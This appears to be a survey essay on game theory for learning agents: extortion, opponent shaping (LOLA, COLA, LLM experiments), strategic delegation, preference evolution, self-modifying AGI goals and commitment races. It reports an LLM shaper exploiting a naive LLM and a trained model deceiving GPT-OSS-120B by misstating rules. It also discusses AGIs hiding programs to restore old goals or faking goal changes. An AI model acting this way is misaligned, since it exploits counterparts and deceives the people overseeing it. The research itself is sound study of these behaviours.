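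| Player 1's extortion factor | Player 1's score | Player 2's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

Player 1 now gains by demanding less. Until player 1 learns this, player 2 gets 1.4 instead of the 1.91 it could have had by giving in, so the method benefits player 2 only if player 1 adapts soon enough.

If both players know about these strategies, they can also make a treaty. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a published discussion of the paper, Press suggests that each player fix the other's score at 3. A player that secretly breaks the treaty can't raise its own score, and the other player can punish it by lowering that score for a while.

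### Anticipating the rival's next step

Extortion strategies are derived with algebra, but a learner can also discover ways to influence its rival on its own. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this, called LOLA. It started a line of research now known as opponent shaping, in which a player chooses its strategy partly for its effect on how the other player will revise theirs.

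Let x1 and x2 be the numbers that define the two players' strategies, and V1 and V2 the players' expected payoffs. A naive learner tries to raise V1(x1, x2). A LOLA learner tries to raise

V1(x1, x2 + Δx2), where Δx2 = η × ∂V2/∂x2.

Here Δx2 is the step that a naive rival would take next, and η is its assumed step size. The rival's step depends on x1, because player 1's strategy affects what is profitable for player 2. Earlier work also predicted the rival's step, but only to find the best reply to it. LOLA takes into account that player 1 can change that step.

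If each strategy is a single number, player 1 moves x1 in the direction given by

∂V1/∂x1 + η × (∂V1/∂x2) × (∂²V2/∂x1∂x2).

The first term is ordinary naive learning. The second multiplies how much player 1 gains from a change in x2 by how much x1 affects the direction in which player 2 learns. (LOLA leaves out one further effect, which is that changing x1 also changes how much x2 matters to player 1.)

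The responsive player from earlier shows why this helps. Let x1 be r and x2 be q, and suppose player 1 starts at r = 0 against a rival that cooperates half the time. The first term is zero, so a naive learner does not become more responsive. In the second term, player 1's payoff rises with q at a rate of 3.5, and the slope that player 2 follows, 3.5r − 1.5, rises with r at the same rate. The extra term is therefore 12.25η, so player 1 becomes more responsive. Once r passes 3/7, player 2's slope is positive, and its naive steps make it cooperate more.

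The same calculation has the opposite result if the players can't reward or punish each other's moves. If each cooperates with a fixed probability, player 2's slope is −(1 + p), so it learns to defect faster when player 1 cooperates more. LOLA's extra term then makes player 1 defect sooner than a naive learner would.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on strategies that remember one round, with d = 0.96 and payoffs of 0 for defecting against a cooperator, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating against a defector. In 50 runs, pairs of LOLA learners played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs. A separate comparison gave these average payoffs per round:

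| Learner | Its payoff against a naive learner | Its payoff against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A player does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two its rival uses. A naive learner facing a LOLA learner gets less than its rival but more than it would against another naive learner.

LOLA learners also cooperated in a simple video game in which players collect coins and hurt the other player by taking coins of that player's colour. When they had access to the exact parameters of the rival's neural network, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the rival's strategy from its moves. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

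### When both players anticipate

LOLA adjusts a player's strategy to influence how its rival learns, and it assumes that the rival is a naive learner. If both players use LOLA, that assumption is wrong for both.

One response is to use higher-order LOLA. A second-order learner assumes that its rival uses ordinary LOLA, a third-order learner assumes that its rival is second-order, and so on. Foerster and colleagues found that the second-order version scored −1.17 against LOLA, slightly worse than the −1.04 LOLA scored against itself, and took this as a sign that there might be no arms race. They tested only this kind of exploitation, and left open whether a rival that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

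Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, give a precise definition of what is missing. Two learning rules are consistent if each player's step is the best small adjustment given the step that the other will really take. If f1 and f2 are the two steps, this means that

f1 = α × ∂/∂x1 of V1(x1, x2 + f2), and f2 = α × ∂/∂x2 of V2(x1 + f1, x2),

where α is the step size. Each step appears in the equation for the other, so this is the same kind of circle as two programs that try to simulate each other. Climbing through the orders of LOLA solves the equations if the steps settle down, but in some games they grow without limit. Willi and colleagues instead train two neural networks to satisfy both equations at once, a method they call COLA.

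Many researchers had suspected that the inconsistency explained a fault in LOLA that Willi and colleagues call arrogance, because each player expects to influence the other without having to adjust to the other's influence. This happens in one of their test games, where two players choose numbers x and y, and player 1 gets 2x − (x + y)² while player 2 gets 2y − (x + y)². Each wants a large number for itself, but both lose if the total is too high. Naive learners stop when the total reaches 1. Two LOLA learners push it higher because each expects the other to back down. With α = 0.1, the total settles at about 1.31, and the players' average payoff is 0.41 lower than that of naive learners.

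Consistency reduces this loss but doesn't remove it. As the order of LOLA rises, the total in this example approaches about 1.17, an average loss of 0.2 per player. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent learners can also leave an outcome at which naive learners would stay. Players that anticipate their rivals correctly can therefore still end up in a contest over who will give way.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the result depended on how large a learning step the learners expected their rival to take. When they expected small steps, every method that Willi and colleagues tried ended in mutual defection. When they expected large steps, COLA found a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat and came close to the best combined payoff. In an ultimatum game where player 1 could offer to split $10 equally or keep $8, COLA was the only method that consistently reached the equal split, and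 it did so only when it expected large steps.

### Extortion as a step towards cooperation

If two players both use fixed extortion strategies with a factor of 3, each player's score minus 1 must be three times the other's score minus 1, which is possible only if both score 1. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) examines what this means for populations in which successful strategies spread. In very small populations, beating one's opponent matters a lot, and extortion can last. In large populations, extorters meet each other too often, and generous strategies replace them.

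Extortion helps a population move from defection to cooperation. Extorters lose nothing when they appear among constant defectors, and once they are common, other players gain by cooperating with them. When Hilbe and colleagues removed extortion strategies from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found a similar sequence in learning agents (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). Their agents were small neural networks with a memory of the whole 100-round game. The payoffs were 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating against a defector. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen strategies that depended only on the previous round, without being told which kind of rival it faced.

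Unlike LOLA, this training makes no calculation of the rival's next step. Each agent just learns to raise its own payoff, yet over ten runs the agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues tested the stages separately:

1. They trained an agent only against the random strategies. It learned to work out during a game what its rival was doing and to switch to the best reply. Its network stayed the same during the game, but its behaviour adapted much as a naive learner's would.
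2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, taking the larger share by making cooperation the frozen agent's best reply.
3. They then trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and further training strengthened the effect until both cooperated.

Two extorters with fixed strategies would hold each other to the payoff for mutual defection, but the extorters in the third stage didn't, because they could still adapt.

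Two changes to the training led to defection instead. In one, the agents played only against each other, so they didn't need to learn to work out what kind of rival they faced. In the other, each agent received a label at the start that identified its rival, so it didn't need to adapt during the game and its rivals had no adaptation to influence.

The result is less reliable with some training methods. With a standard method, some pairs of extorters cooperated at first but later went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models, which also train on varied material and adapt to their input, could learn to cooperate in the same way. Their experiments don't test this, because they cover only small networks playing the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

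### Language models as learners and shapers

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model could influence another's training. They used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games and saw a running count of earlier outcomes, so it could learn how its behaviour in one game affected its rival's behaviour in later ones.

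Two naive learners ended up defecting and got 1.00 each. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper got 3.96 and the naive learner 0.10, averaged over five runs. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the rival cooperating, and finally cut back again. Giving one naive learner a count of the earlier moves in the same game made no difference, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the result.

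This goes beyond Press and Dyson's extortion, where a rival that accepts extortion still gets at least 1, which limits the extorter to about 3.67 with these payoffs. The naive learner could have raised its score from 0.10 to at least 1 by always defecting, but its training had led it away from that strategy. The scores were measured after training ended, so they don't show whether the learner would eventually have recovered.

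Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, wanted models that would cooperate without being open to this kind of treatment. They first showed that ordinary training made several open models greedy in three games, even when the models were fairly cooperative to begin with. They then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage is how much better a move turns out than the player's average prospects at that point. Ordinary training reinforces moves in proportion to the player's own advantage, A1. Advantage Alignment uses

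A1 now + β × d × (A2 now) × (discounted sum of A1 in earlier rounds),

where A2 is the rival's advantage and β sets the weight of the extra term. If player 1 has been doing well, the extra term reinforces moves that help player 2, and if player 1 has been doing badly, it reinforces moves that hurt player 2. The formula comes from a model of how the rival's behaviour responds to its prospects, but it works much like reciprocity.

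In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, models trained this way averaged 2.96 a round against each other, compared with 1.0 when β was zero. In a harder game, two players divided coins that each round were worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Neither knew at first who had the higher value, so they exchanged messages before stating how many coins they wanted. Both did best over time by being honest and letting the player with the higher value take the coins.

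Piche and colleagues then froze one player and trained another to earn as much as possible against it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to do little reasoning, the learner found ways to take more than its share. It sometimes misstated the rule that decided who valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted it. Against a frozen model trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner learned to cooperate because cooperation was its best reply.

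Two of the method's eight training runs ended in greedy play. All the successful models belonged to the Qwen 2.5 family, and three attempts with another model broke down. Training also needs access to the rival's advantages, which a real competitor might not reveal, though the finished model can play without them. Tests with a frozen player can't show what happens if the cooperative model keeps learning from rivals that try to change it.

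### When anticipation leads to reciprocity

Exploitation is easiest when only one player anticipates the other's learning. A naive learner treats each situation as permanent and improves its payoff within it, so a patient rival can choose a series of situations that leads the learner where the rival wants. This is easier if the rival changes more slowly than the learner, as the language-model shaper did, or not at all, as with fixed extortion. Reciprocity is more likely when each player can affect what the other learns and withhold cooperation until the terms improve.

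The effect of shaping also depends on the game's payoffs. Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same training method in several games. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the shaper won almost every round. In a stag hunt where mutual cooperation pays 4 each, naive pairs averaged 1.30, while pairs with a shaper averaged 3.96 each. When they changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that the shaper got 6 for mutual cooperation, it steered the naive learner into cooperating, which raised the learner's payoff from 1 to 2.86. None of these experiments paired two shapers, so they don't show how two language-model shapers would affect each other.

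Piche and colleagues trained some models to maximise the players' combined payoff in the coin game, but these models didn't learn to reciprocate either. They cooperated unconditionally, averaging 49.9 with each other but only 17.5 against greedy models, which got 50.6. Models trained with Advantage Alignment got 26.2 against greedy models, which got 30.0. Against the unconditional cooperators, they got 44.9 and the cooperators got 37.1, so a model that learns to reciprocate may still exploit a rival that never punishes it.

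A learner can limit its losses without anticipating anything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could switch permanently to defection if its average payoff fell below 1. This rule would have protected the language model that ended up with 0.10. It would not stop extortion, because the victim still gets more than 1.

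## Changing one's own goals instead of one's moves

Naive learners and opponent shapers both change how they play but keep the same goal. A player that can rewrite itself could change its goal too. If nobody else reacts, an agent that judges every change by its present goal has no reason to do this. But rivals who know a player's goal can predict what it will do and respond accordingly, so adopting a different goal may help the player achieve its present one.

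### An incumbent that enjoys a fight

Suppose the earlier market, with an incumbent and a potential entrant, has no switching costs and the entrant moves first. The entrant enters because the incumbent would get 5 by tolerating it and only 2 by fighting. If the incumbent could credibly threaten to fight, the entrant would stay out to avoid a payoff of −10, and the incumbent would get 12.

Now suppose that before the entrant decides, the incumbent changes its goal so that fighting an entrant is worth an extra 4 to it. Fighting is now worth 6 to the incumbent and tolerating is worth 5. The entrant sees this and stays out, so the incumbent gets 12. The incumbent doesn't need to be bound to its threat, because it would now choose to fight. It also never has to fight, so changing its goal doesn't reduce its payoff.

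If the entrant doesn't notice the change, it enters, and the incumbent fights and gets 2 by its old goal instead of 5. Let s be the probability that the entrant notices, and suppose that otherwise it assumes the old goal. The change is worthwhile by the old goal if

12s + 2(1 − s) ≥ 5, or s ≥ 0.3.

### Owners who tell managers to sell too much

A player can get the same effect by handing its decisions to someone with different aims. Economists call this strategic delegation. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study two firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner hires a manager and decides how much the manager's pay depends on profit and how much on sales revenue. The managers learn each other's contracts and then choose how much to produce.

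Suppose two firms face a price of 120 minus their total output, and each unit costs 60 to make. If one manager's pay depends three-quarters on profit and one-quarter on sales revenue, only three-quarters of the cost is deducted from that pay, so the manager acts as if a unit cost 45 and produces more. The other manager expects a lower price and produces less.

| Managers' incentives | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
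|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both: profit only | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 | 400 |
| Firm 1: 25% sales; firm 2: profit only | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 | 225 |
| Both: 20% sales | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 | 288 |

The second row shows owner 1's best choice if owner 2 rewards only profit. The third row shows the equilibrium. Both owners would prefer the first row to the third, but each would gain by leaving the first, much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

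The result reverses if the firms sell slightly different products and compete on price. A firm that charges more leads its rival to charge more too, so owners penalise managers for sales, prices rise and both firms gain. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same contrast. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it wants its manager to maximise profit. Fershtman and Judd show that the distortion also shrinks towards zero as the number of competing firms grows.

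Owners with a wider choice of contracts can do much better. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that if everyone knows the contracts, delegation can make any Pareto optimal outcome the only subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

### Why small distortions tend to survive

Goals can also change without anyone choosing them. In models of the evolution of preferences, individuals inherit their goals and pursue them as well as they can, but their actual payoffs determine how fast their type spreads. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove in *What to maximize if you must* that selection usually doesn't favour individuals whose goal is simply to maximise their actual payoff. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some amount of distortion benefits the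 player, and selection doesn't remove it.

An earlier version of the paper attributes the benefit to the distortion's effect on how opponents play. The two firms show how this works. Suppose manager 1 acts as if a unit cost 60 − t, while manager 2 knows this and maximises profit. Firm 1's output rises by 2t/3 and firm 2's falls by t/3. This affects firm 1's profit in two ways:

- Its own extra output lowers its profit by 4t²/9.
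- Firm 2's cut raises firm 1's profit by 20t/3 + 2t²/9.

At t = 1, firm 1 loses 0.44 from the first effect and gains 6.89 from the second. The loss is small because firm 1 started at its best output, where a slight change makes little difference to its profit. A slight change in the rival's output affects firm 1's profit much more. Firm 1's profit is highest at t = 15, where it reaches 450, as in the second row of the table.

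If distorting its goal in one direction provokes a harmful reaction from the rival, a player can gain by distorting it in the other. But this reasoning applies only when players can adjust their moves by small amounts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose goal changes only slightly still prefers to defect, so its rival has nothing new to react to.

### Goals that rivals can't see

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) compares populations in which players can see each other's goals with populations in which they can't. Players can have any goal and are matched at random. If goals are visible, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give both players more if they both used it. If goals are hidden, only Nash equilibria of the game with the actual payoffs can be stable.

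The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a new goal can spread. Suppose everyone cares only about their own payoff, so all players defect and get 1. A few newcomers value mutual cooperation at 6, although it pays only 3. When two of them meet and recognise each other, both can cooperate, because defecting against a cooperator is worth only 5 to them. They defect against everyone else. The newcomers' average payoff is therefore above 1, and their goal spreads.

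If goals are hidden, newcomers can't recognise each other. Even if they had taken over and were all cooperating, a player who cared only about its own payoff could defect unnoticed and get 5 every time. Selfish players would then spread until cooperation collapsed.

Between these extremes, the quality of the information matters. Dekel and colleagues found that a signal that fully reveals the rival's goal can upset an equilibrium even if players rarely receive it. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that a signal with almost no information can't upset any strict Nash equilibrium, however often players receive it. (An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by switching alone.)

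Slight noise can also undermine a deliberate commitment, as *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows for a player who moves first. Similarly, suppose manager 2 expects owner 1 to reward sales and therefore produces 15 units, but sees the contract imperfectly. If the contract looks different from what manager 2 expected, manager 2 attributes the difference to noise and still produces 15. Owner 1 could then switch back to rewarding only profit, so that manager 1 would produce 22.5 units and firm 1 would earn about 506 instead of 450. Manager 2 can foresee this, so the commitment fails if the players don't randomise.

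A hidden goal can still matter if the rival already expects it. An entrant that believes the incumbent likes fighting stays out, and the incumbent loses nothing by actually having that taste, since it never has to fight. But if the entrant expects an ordinary incumbent, a secret change of goal won't keep it out. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* proves that when players move in turn and both can sign hidden contracts, those contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, including outcomes that subgame perfection would rule out. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, find that hidden delegation can also help, depending on whether the delegate receives incentives or instructions, whether the game may repeat, and how likely the rival is to observe the arrangement.

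Players who choose their own partners may keep unselfish goals even when goals are hidden. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), the goals that survive under these conditions combine concern for efficiency with favouritism towards one's own group. This favouritism encourages similar players to pair up.

### Giving one's own agent false payoffs

A rival may also learn about a changed goal from behaviour alone. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who have learning agents play a repeated game for them. Each user enters their payoffs once, and the two agents then play each other many times. The agents minimise regret, meaning that in the long run each does about as well as it would have done by repeating the best single move against its rival's actual moves. Each agent pursues the payoffs its user entered, so a user who enters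 false payoffs changes the agent's goal.

One of their examples is a variant of matching pennies:

| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays top** | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays bottom** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

User 1 enters the payoff of 2 and user 2 enters the payoff of 3, and either can lie. The other payoffs are fixed. If both tell the truth, the agents' moves never settle down, but their average frequencies approach the game's only equilibrium, in which agent 1 plays Top two-thirds of the time and agent 2 plays Left two-fifths of the time. User 1's average payoff is 1/5 and user 2's is 1/3.

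Now suppose user 1 enters 1 instead of 2. Agent 1 then has less reason to play top and starts playing bottom more often. Agent 2 responds by playing left more, because left pays it 3 against bottom. This makes top attractive to agent 1 again. In the equilibrium of the declared game, agent 2 plays left half the time, which makes agent 1 indifferent between its moves. Agent 1 again plays top two-thirds of the time, because agent 2's payoffs haven't changed. By the declared payoffs, agent 1 averages 0, but by the true payoffs, user 1 gets

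2/3 × (1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1) + 1/3 × (−1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3.

The lie raises user 1's payoff from 1/5 to 1/3. Agent 2 never sees the declared payoff, but it learns from the moves that result.

User 2 can gain by lying too:

| User 1 enters | User 2 enters | User 1's true payoff | User 2's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 3 (true) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 (true) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 (true) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
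| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

If both enter 1, both do better than if they told the truth, but each could gain more by entering a lower number. The users' only equilibrium is in the last row, where user 1 exaggerates, user 2 understates, and both get exactly what they would have got by telling the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in all two-move games with opposed interests like these.

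Other games turn out differently. If two firms' owners enter false production costs into learning agents, an owner who lies alone earns 450, but each earns 288 when both lie, the same profits as with Fershtman and Judd's managers. In another example, user 1 gets 2 if both users are truthful, because its agent has a move that is better whatever the rival does. User 1 can get more by making another move look attractive to its agent. When both users manipulate their agents, their payoffs approach 3 and 4, and both do better than if they had been truthful.

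These results cover games where average play has only one possible long-run outcome. Kolumbus and Nisan show that in games with several possible outcomes, some regret-minimising agents never settle on any of them, even on average.

A rival can also gain by changing a player's payoffs. Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023), in *Game Manipulators*, give this example:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
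|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays T** | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Move B is always better for player 1 than move T, so it plays B and both players get 10. Player 2 then makes a binding offer: player 1 must either pay 3 up front or accept a reward of 2 whenever it plays T. If player 1 refuses to pay, T becomes its better move, player 2 replies with L, and player 1 gets 6. If it pays, it keeps 7. Player 1 therefore pays to avoid the reward, because the reward would change its preferred move and therefore player 2's reply. Ramírez and colleagues found in simulations that learning agents don't always reach the predicted outcome, so making such an offer can backfire.

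### An agent that rewrites its utility function

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's or greater. A utility function is a numerical description of what an agent wants. They argue that such an agent may change its own if three conditions hold:

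- It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

Miller and colleagues argue that the first condition can be met when others respond to the agent's goal itself. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it changes what it wants, so changing only its behaviour would not help. If others responded only to behaviour, the condition would seem contradictory, because the agent could adopt whatever behaviour served its old goal better and keep that goal.

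Promises and threats are more ordinary cases. An agent may want to promise Alice a reward for being nice, but once she has been nice, it would rather keep the reward. If she expects this, she has no reason to be nice. The agent can make its promise believable by visibly giving itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. Omohundro argued that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals, but in 2008 he made an exception for a similar case, in which an agent gives itself a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms it, and shows this desire to its opponents.

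A good reputation can also make promises believable, but it works less well for agents that can rewrite themselves. An agent that has broken a promise could regain trust by making itself honest afterwards, so it has less to lose by breaking the promise. And once others know that an agent could make itself honest, they may take its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty.

For bargaining, Miller and colleagues consider two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both agents have this aversion, neither gets anything. Suppose that two ordinary agents split the money equally:

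| | Agent 2 keeps its goal | Agent 2 adopts the aversion |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 keeps its goal** | $50, $50 | $20, $80 |
| **Agent 1 adopts the aversion** | $80, $20 | $0, $0 |

If agent 1 changes its goal first and agent 2 sees it, agent 2 does better by keeping its old goal and accepting $20. If they choose at the same time and neither can tell what the other will do, in one equilibrium each adopts the aversion with probability 0.6. Each then averages $32, less than the $50 they would get if neither could change its goal.

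Miller and colleagues conclude that a smarter agent, with a better grasp of game theory, would change its goals differently from a less intelligent one. This conflicts with what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that in any environment, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If many agents compete so hard that a slight disadvantage is fatal, they might give up nearly all their original goals. An agent far more powerful than the rest would have little reason to change its goals. Miller and colleagues support these claims with examples, not a formal model, and stress that they are uncertain which changes would help in real negotiations.

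### A goal that outlives its use

A player that changes its goal keeps acting on the new one after the change has influenced its rival. If another entrant enters by mistake, or because it can't read the incumbent's goal, the incumbent will fight it, even though tolerating the entrant would serve the incumbent's old goal better.

A goal that helps in one game can hurt in another. Suppose an agent that can't lie has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and only raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. If these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 8 to the agent, a known liar gets 8, because the attacker learns nothing from its statements. The honest agent averages 5, because it announces that its castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is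 weak.

Later changes to an agent's goals may cause even more damage. Miller and colleagues imagine one agent that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Then a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating with it outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Both changes looked good to the paperclip agent when it made them, but the result is a disaster by its original goal.

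The agent could guard against this by including in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be bad by the standards of its original goal. But allies may trust it less if its original goal can still block changes. They would also worry about changes that made it easy for the agent to drop its new goal.

### A goal that is only for show

An agent would often serve its original goal best if its rivals believed it had changed that goal when it hadn't. The incumbent would like the entrant to think it enjoys fighting, but would rather tolerate the entrant if it came in anyway. Rivals know this, so they will look for hard-to-fake evidence that the goal has changed.

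An agent could also change its goal for real but hide a program that later restores the old goal. Its new self wouldn't want this, so Miller and colleagues expect such agents to spend resources searching for programs their earlier selves might have hidden. The search reduces the benefit of changing goals, and so does the suspicion that a hidden program exists.

*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) gives a condition for cooperation to survive deception. In its model, players can deceive their opponents in some matches and see each other's preferences in the rest. Under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is less than the effective cost of deception, which depends on how often deception succeeds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so the effective cost would have to be more than 2.

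### Whether a fixed policy would do as well

The incumbent could keep its goal and still deter the entrant by freezing a program that fights every entrant. If rivals can read the program and know that it will run, they will stay out for the same reason. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, concern for others is no longer the only evolutionarily stable way to play if players can commit to an action regardless of what they believe about their opponent.

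Fershtman and Judd considered the same alternative for firms, in which an owner could order the manager to produce a fixed quantity. The rival's contract could not then influence that manager. If demand and costs are certain, the outcome in which both firms produce 20 units and earn 400 is again an equilibrium. The outcome with sales incentives is still an equilibrium too, but Fershtman and Judd think owners would avoid it because both earn less. When market conditions are uncertain, a fixed quantity is less attractive because owners want managers to respond to information that arrives after they sign the contract.

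A frozen program can include responses to new information, but only those its designer thought of. If fighting unexpectedly lowered the incumbent's payoff by 50 instead of 3, a program that fights every entrant would still fight, while an incumbent that values fighting at an extra 4 would not. This flexibility helps the incumbent, but a rival can check a simple rule more easily than it can work out what a goal will lead to in every situation. Changing a goal can also redirect a rival's hostility. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an agent that wants paperclips gives itself a strong aversion to green ones, so that future enemies will make green paperclips to hurt it. This resembles a surrogate goal, which a player adopts so that threats will target something its original goal doesn't value.

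## Committing before seeing the rival

An incumbent that visibly enjoys fighting deters an entrant only because the entrant looks before it decides. If the entrant had already committed to entering, the incumbent would have gained nothing by changing its goal. So a player whose rivals adapt to what they see may do better to commit to a strategy before looking at them.

### Blind commitment in Chicken

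In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. This section uses the following payoffs:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −10, −10 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A player does best to swerve if its rival dares and to dare if its rival swerves. There are therefore two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and each player prefers the one in which it dares. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver does best to swerve.

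Suppose each player can bind itself to dare before the game starts. If one commits first, the other sees the commitment and swerves, so the first gets 5 and the other gets 1. If neither commits, they sign an agreement to swerve and get 3 each.

Now suppose both must decide at the same moment, without seeing what the other does. Let p be the probability that the rival commits. The two options are worth

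commit: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

stay free: 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p.

Committing and staying free have the same expected payoff when p = 2/13, or about 15%, so in the symmetric equilibrium each player commits with that probability. Both stay free 71.6% of the time, exactly one commits 26% of the time, and both commit and crash 2.4% of the time. Each player's average payoff is about 2.69, so both would be better off if neither could commit.

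A worse crash makes the players more careful. If a crash gave each player −100 instead of −10, each would commit with probability 2/103, they would crash less than once in 2,600 games, and each would average 2.96. But this works only if each player correctly estimates how likely the other is to commit. With the crash at −10, a player that thinks its rival will commit with probability below 2/13 should commit for certain, so two players who each estimate the other's probability at 10% will crash every time.

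### A simple program against an unlimited player

A known inability to adapt can work like a commitment. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a repeated game between a player that can use any strategy and one that can use only finite automata. A finite automaton is a program with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and what happens in the round determines its next state. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs only two states.

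Gilboa and Samet also required the automaton to be connected, meaning it can reach any state from any other. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain that this excludes "vengeful" strategies such as grim trigger.

Against connected automata, the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any other strategy against every such automaton. Roughly, the player experiments until it knows enough about the automaton, then plays the best reply. Its early mistakes don't matter, because it can always undo them and only the long-run average counts.

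The limited player can take advantage of this. In repeated Chicken, a program with a single state that always dares gets 5 a round in the long run, because the unlimited player learns to swerve and accept 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, four states are enough:

| State | Program's move | Next state if the rival cooperates | Next state if the rival defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
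| 3 | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Defect | 1 | 4 |

The rival's best reply is to cooperate in every round. Its payoff then alternates between 0 and 3, for an average of 1.5, while the program averages 4. If the rival defects in state 2, it gets 5 once but must then take 0 in states 3 and 4 to return to state 1, which lowers its average to 1.25. If it always defects, it averages 1.

Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail, and their subtitle is "The Tyranny of the Weak". Blackmail doesn't work in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, because there the unlimited player can hold the automaton to its threat point.

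As with extortion, refusing to give in doesn't help against a program that can't change. The unlimited player may also stop trying before it learns the best reply. Fortnow and Whang describe a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that works like a combination lock, defecting until its rival plays a secret sequence of moves. For any strategy the rival might use, some lock with n states will keep defecting for at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, which is more than 500 million when n is 30.

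### The race to commit

In Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the advantage of committing first becomes a general danger for agents that can rewrite themselves. The argument has six steps:

1. Some agents choose purely by the expected consequences of their options, and don't care whether someone's past bad behaviour created those options. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists.
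2. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would cost it more, unless giving in would do enough damage to its reputation.
3. Others can foresee this, so an agent that commits first can largely control what a consequentialist does later.
4. Being first depends on what each agent knows, not on the clock. An agent that finds out about a rival's commitment, or works it out by reasoning, will adapt to it. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they learn much, or even think much, about their rivals.
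5. An agent that commits early knows less, so it is more likely to choose a bad commitment.
6. Two agents can commit in ignorance of each other and lock in a result that is disastrous for both.

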